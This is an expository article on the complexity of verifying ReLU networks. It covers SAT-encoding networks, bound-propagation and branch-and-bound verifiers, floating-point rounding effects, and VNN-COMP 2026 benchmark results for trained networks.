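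To encode a·b = 1, the network uses another uncertain weight, q, on two connections. One starts at the input and produces q, and the other starts at the node for a and produces q·a. The output constraints q = b and q·a = 1 together imply a·b = 1.

None of these nodes needs a ReLU. If the weights were exact, the network would be linear and a single linear program would answer the query. Uncertainty in the weights alone therefore takes the problem from P to ∃ℝ-complete. The result holds even if the tolerances shrink like any fixed inverse power of the number of weights.

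The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections. This is realistic for convolutional networks, which use each stored weight many times. The complexity is unknown if every weight appears only once and has its own tolerance, or if only one weight is faulty. If each weight takes its value from a finite list, the problem is again in NP, because the faulty weights and an activation pattern form a short certificate.

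The repair problem is to decide whether some change to at most k weights makes an unsafe network's output safe for every allowed input. It involves an alternation of quantifiers and a product of unknowns. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. If they can be any real numbers within linear constraints, the paper places it in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ. The paper conjectures that repair is complete for the class given in each case.

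## What verification software does with these networks and with trained ones

A complete verifier must decide in a finite number of steps whether any of infinitely many inputs violates a property. Most current programs compute an upper bound on the output over a region of inputs, and split the region if the bound is too high to rule out a violation. On networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the first bound is never low enough, and each split amounts to guessing a variable's truth value. On many trained networks, a few splits or none are enough to reach an answer.

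### Bounds and splits

If the query forbids an output y of t or more, a verifier can prove the network safe in a region by showing that y stays below t throughout it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the standard ways to compute such a bound. Interval bound propagation, which takes the least computation, works out the lowest and highest value of every node from the ranges in the previous layer. It treats the nodes of a layer as if they could all reach their extremes at once, so its ranges quickly become too wide.

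Tighter methods keep track of how each node depends on the input. The difficulty is the bend in the ReLU. Let z be the total at a ReLU node, and suppose z lies between l and u over the region. If l ≥ 0, the node always passes z on, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the node is decided, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the node is undecided, and the verifier replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

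h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The points (z, h) that satisfy these constraints form a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. This triangle relaxation allows every value the network can compute and some it cannot. Maximising y under it is a linear program, and the result is an upper bound on the true maximum.

Programs such as CROWN compute bounds without solving a linear program. They keep the upper line of each triangle but use a single lower line, h ≥ λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1, and combine these lines from the output back to the input. A later version, α-CROWN, optimizes the slopes to tighten the bound.

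If the bound is still t or more, the result is "unknown", and an incomplete verifier stops there. A complete verifier continues with a method called branch and bound. It picks an undecided node and splits the region into a part where z ≥ 0 and a part where z ≤ 0. The node is decided in each part, so the bounds there can become tighter. It keeps splitting until it has shown every part to be safe or has found a violation. Once every node in a part is decided, the network is linear on that part and a linear program gives its exact maximum, so the search always ends. α,β-CROWN, the program that Vorobyov and Ilyushin extend, bounds thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

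### The one-hidden-layer network by hand

The network y = |x1 − ½| + … + |xn − ½| − h1 − … − hm has one hidden layer and one output, and is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is n/2, which the network gives only at satisfying assignments.

Two ReLU nodes compute each distance |x − ½|. Their totals, x − ½ and ½ − x, both range from −½ to ½, so both nodes are undecided. The upper sides of their triangles are x/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to ½. Under the relaxation, every input can therefore be treated as being ½ away from the midpoint, even an input of exactly ½.

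The output node subtracts the clause nodes, so maximizing the output makes each of them as small as possible. The lower sides of the triangle match the ReLU, so the relaxation is exact at these nodes. At the point (½, …, ½), each clause has three literals of value ½, and its node outputs max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0. For every formula with three literals per clause, the relaxed maximum is therefore n/2, which equals the threshold. The network's real output at this point is 0.

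For formula B, the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables, the threshold is 1.5 and the true maximum of y is 0.5. Interval bounds give only y ≤ 3, because they treat both nodes of each distance as able to reach ½ at the same time. The next table shows how splitting changes the relaxed maximum.

| Sides fixed so far | Relaxed maximum | A point that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | (½, ½, ½) |
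| x1 ≥ ½ | 1.5 | (1, ½, ½) |
| x1 ≥ ½ and x2 ≥ ½ | 1 | (¾, ¾, ½) |
| x1, x2 and x3 all ≥ ½ | 0.5 | (1, 1, 1) |

The first split achieves nothing. Fixing x1 ≥ ½ decides both of x1's nodes and makes its distance exactly x1 − ½, which is still ½ at x1 = 1. There, the clauses that contain ¬x1 lose that literal, but their other two literals are worth ½ each, so the sum is 1 and the clause nodes still output 0.

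After the second split, the clauses ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 and ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 have only x3 left to share. The totals at their nodes are x1 + x2 − x3 − 1 and x1 + x2 + x3 − 2. A ReLU always outputs at least half its total, whatever the sign, so together these two nodes output at least half of 2x1 + 2x2 − 3. The other six clause nodes output at least 0, and the relaxed distance of x3 is at most ½. This gives

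y ≤ (x1 − ½) + (x2 − ½) + ½ − (x1 + x2 − 3/2) = 1

α-CROWN carries out this calculation, with a slope of ½ at two clause nodes and 0 at the others. The bound is below 1.5, so this part is safe. Formula B contains every sign pattern, so the other three combinations of sides for x1 and x2 give the same bound. The verifier therefore proves safety with seven bounds (one at the start, two after the first split and four after the second), without fixing x3. If the query used the lower threshold n/2 − ½ = 1, which the margin also permits, the bound of 1 would not be enough, and all four parts would need a third split.

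### Splits as truth assignments

Choosing a side of ½ for x1 is the same as choosing its truth value, so a set of splits on the distance nodes is a partial assignment. The program uses the relaxed maximum to determine whether it can rule out every completion of that assignment.

The relaxed maximum stays at n/2 only if every fixed variable is 0 or 1 and every clause sum is at least 1. Assume that each clause has three different variables. A clause with a true literal meets this condition, and so does a clause with two free literals, since both can be ½. If a clause has two false literals and one free one, the free literal has to be 1. This may leave another clause with only one free literal, which then has to be 1 too. The relaxed maximum falls below n/2 exactly when this chain of forced values ends in a contradiction, because otherwise the remaining variables can all be ½.

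This chain is called unit propagation in the context of SAT solvers, the programs that decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The classic solving method, from the early 1960s, guesses a value, propagates, and backtracks at a contradiction. On this network, branch and bound with the triangle relaxation performs the same search, but it solves a numerical problem at each step, while a SAT solver only looks through some clauses. For formula A, the satisfiable example with four variables, fixing x2 to true and x3 to false forces x4 to be true. A point that attains the relaxed maximum of 2 then has x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 1, and setting x1 to either 0 or 1 turns it into a real violation.

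The comparison also gives a lower bound on running time that does not depend on whether P equals NP. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with a large enough fixed number of clauses per variable almost always require exponentially long proofs in resolution, the proof system behind this kind of search. A verifier that splits only on the distance nodes and bounds with triangles therefore almost always takes exponential time on networks that encode these formulas. Other verifiers might do better because they can split on clause nodes or add inequalities derived from earlier splits. The verifier NeuralSAT borrows conflict learning from SAT solvers and records combinations of node states that have failed, so that it never explores them again.

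### Formula networks as test cases

If we know whether a formula is satisfiable, we also know the correct verdict for the network that encodes it. We rarely know the correct verdict for a trained network, because a claim of safety could be wrong even if no program finds a violation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* therefore includes 96 formula networks, called SAT ReLU, in a larger test set for software verifiers, which check C programs and model the rounding of every arithmetic operation.

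The formulas have between 5 and 144 variables and one to six clauses per variable. Half are satisfiable. To build a satisfiable formula, the generator picks an assignment and adds random clauses that the assignment satisfies. To build an unsatisfiable one, it starts from the contradiction x1 ∧ ¬x1, then repeatedly replaces a random clause C with the two clauses C ∨ xk and C ∨ ¬xk. Splitting every clause this way, first on x2 and then on x3, produces Formula B. The clauses can have different lengths, but the clause gadget works for any length.

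To force Boolean inputs, each network uses the gadget x − max(0, 2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. One output is the sum of these values and has to be 0. The other has to reach 1, which it does only if every clause is true. The smallest network has 15 hidden nodes and the largest 1,152, with about 170,000 weights and biases. The triangle relaxation fails here for the same reason as before: it allows max(0, 2x − 1) to be as large as x, so under the relaxation the gadget can output 0 for any x between 0 and 1.

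Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per network.

| Software verifier | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 41 | 24 | 31 |
| ESBMC | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Pinaka | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| PeSCo | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| 2LS, CPAChecker, DIVINE, UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 96 each |

ESBMC solved all twelve networks with five variables and four of those with eight variables, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. A formula with eight variables has only 256 assignments to check, so the difficulty of the formulas does not explain these failures. CBMC gave 41 correct verdicts out of 65, which is only moderately better than random answers, since half the networks are safe and random answers would be right half the time. Its wrong verdicts all report violations that do not exist. PeSCo's errors are more dangerous, because it declared ten networks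 safe that have violations.

Programs designed for neural networks do far better on the same kind of test. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables. Edoardo Manino, the first author of the software study, also contributed these networks. The time limits average about 100 seconds per network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, four programs, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave the correct verdict on all 100.

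Finding violations was much easier than proving safety. Eight programs found a violation in all 50 satisfiable networks, but two of them, NNV and n2v, proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable networks safe, and a third proved only one. A program can stop searching once it finds a satisfying assignment, but it must rule out every branch to prove a network safe.

These results don't show that formula networks are easy to verify in general. In the software study, every unsatisfiable formula was built in a way that guarantees a short proof of unsatisfiability. Undoing the replacements in reverse order gives a search tree with only one leaf per clause, so even the largest formula, with 144 variables, needs at most 864 leaves if the verifier splits on the right variables. The competition report calls its formulas random but doesn't explain how Manino made the unsatisfiable ones. Either way, a 100-variable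 formula is small for a modern SAT solver.

### Rounding and tolerances

Several gadgets in the reduction depend on exact equality, which rounding in computer arithmetic can break. Rounding does not affect the SAT ReLU networks on Boolean inputs, because every weight, bias and intermediate value is a small whole number that 32-bit arithmetic represents exactly. A satisfying assignment therefore gives an output of exactly 1, regardless of the order in which the program adds the terms.

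With fractional inputs, rounding can change whether the query accepts an input. If a network has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 10⁻⁹, the forcing output in exact arithmetic is 10⁻⁹, so the query rejects this input. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, and if the program adds the inputs before it subtracts the other terms, the forcing output is 0 and the query accepts the input. This does no harm, because an input so close to 0 cannot make a false clause look true. A rounding argument like the one for the earlier gadgets shows that a verifier can accept a forcing output of up to s and a formula output of at least 1 − s without reporting a false violation, as long as s is below ½.

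Other constructions are more sensitive to rounding. The network in Soltanalian's noise theorem has weights of ⅓ and ⅔, which have no exact binary representation. Because of rounding, a query that required the network's exact maximum, m/3, could miss a satisfying assignment, so the threshold has to lie between the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases, as Soltanalian's does. The single-input network that stores an assignment in base-4 digits needs a precision of about 10⁻²⁸ even for formula A, far beyond the roughly seven decimal digits of 32-bit arithmetic.

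Verifiers can also give wrong answers when a bound exactly equals the threshold. One entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that searches for violations, computes α-CROWN bounds, and never splits. If every clause has at least two literals, these bounds cannot prove any SAT ReLU network safe, because the relaxed query always has a solution at the midpoint. But SuperSimple received credit for 31 proofs of safety on these networks, along with 14 penalties for wrong answers. Treating a bound equal to the threshold as if it were below it, or rounding the bound down slightly, would produce this pattern. This is only a likely cause, because the organisers do not explain the errors.

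Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. This could turn a safe query into an unsafe one, so two programs could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the constraints exactly. If its output misses the constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the program that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a program that claimed safety.

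Rounding can also invalidate results about trained networks. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded ones, and the common file format for networks does not fix the order of operations. When Manino and his co-authors translated competition networks into C, the known violations disappeared for 2 of 208 unsafe queries. They also show that the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers, falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 in 32-bit arithmetic when x increases from 15 by about 0.000003. An exact proof that the function never decreases would be correct but would not apply to the program that runs.

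### The record on trained networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed between 1 second and about four hours (14,560 seconds) for each of their robustness queries on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU nodes. Some of their other queries took days or did not finish. The competition still uses these networks, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three programs answered all 186, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than six seconds on each of the first 50 in the published list. Part of this gain comes from faster hardware.

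The competition has also grown. Its regular track had 8 teams and 16 benchmark sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 24 sets with 3,373 queries in 2026. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 2026 queries, or 94%, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

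Almost a third of these queries come from one set of very small text classifiers, so the overall share says less than the results for individual sets:

| Benchmark set | Weights and biases | Inputs that vary | Queries | Best share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5%, or 100% (disputable) |
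| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

On the transformer set, a program called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 queries, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The set's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound programs, because they removed the queries for which they could find adversarial examples. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other sets, so its 100% score is weak evidence.

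The table also shows that size alone does not predict difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every query on the largest network but left many unanswered on transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Some of the queries on the largest network change only a single pixel, and the transformers have more complicated activation functions.

### Why trained networks can be easier

In the formula networks, every ReLU node is undecided at the start, because the query covers the whole cube of inputs and each node's bend lies inside that cube. A robustness query on a trained network covers only a small box around one input. If each coordinate can change by at most r, the total at a first-layer node changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the node is decided whenever its total at the centre of the box is further from 0 than that. At the centre of the cube, a clause node's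 total is −½, but it can change by ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the node is undecided.

The benchmark set ReluSplitter tests this explanation directly. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who created it, take a network and a property and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more undecided nodes. They report that this makes the property harder to verify. Since the function and the property stay the same, the added difficulty must come from how the network represents the function. The set contains both original and rewritten networks. The two best programs still answered all 120 queries, but PyRAT answered only 78%.

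SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how often splitting is unnecessary. It answered 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, or 46%, although about two thirds of these answers were violations, which need no bounds. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 queries that at least one program could prove.

Software can verify even very large networks if they have few inputs. Five programs answered every query on a set of randomly generated networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. This is consistent with the result that verification takes polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but it doesn't prove that this is why the programs succeeded.

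Developers can also train a network to be verifiable by including a computed bound in the training loss. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 queries, 95% finished in time, but for one network 14% did not, and Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for further progress. This kind of training also lowers accuracy and leaves many images without a guarantee. His best network for pixel changes of up to 2/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was correct on 83.5% of unaltered test images and provably robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, no network exceeded 58% accuracy or 36% provable robustness.

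None of these shares describes a typical trained network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the queries and often remove the easy ones. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out every image that plain CROWN can verify. The competition set drawn from Kaulen's networks deliberately includes many queries that had timed out, and the best program answered 63% of the queries in the set.

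### Large models and the case for guarantees

The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from 2024, has 671 billion weights, nearly nine million times as many as the larger of the two transformers and about 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16. In the text classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden nodes then classifies them. The proof covers this small network for a box of such numbers around known rephrasings of a sentence, but it does not cover the language model.

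Memory becomes a limit before the exponential search does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that bound propagation normally keeps all weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics processor. A network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 nodes has about a billion weights, and computing its bounds took 26.8 gigabytes of memory. Sharing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. But in deeper networks this method had to use interval bounds for some nodes, and with six layers the output bounds became looser by as much as 792. A second method stores the weights in pieces and reassembles them one layer at a time. It leaves the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, and this method does not divide them.

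Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite the hardness theorem to explain why a complete verifier needs exponential search in the worst case and why a fast one must sometimes return "unknown". They still favour formal proofs for vehicles, avionics and medical software, because a test covers only one input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* cites both the theorem and the practical difficulty of scaling beyond a few million nodes, but still calls for proofs about the code that actually runs. Soltanalian uses hardness only to argue that noise does not make every network easy to verify, not to argue against verifying typical trained networks. All three treat the theorem as a limit on what a general-purpose verifier can guarantee, and none uses it to argue that guarantees for particular networks are unachievable.
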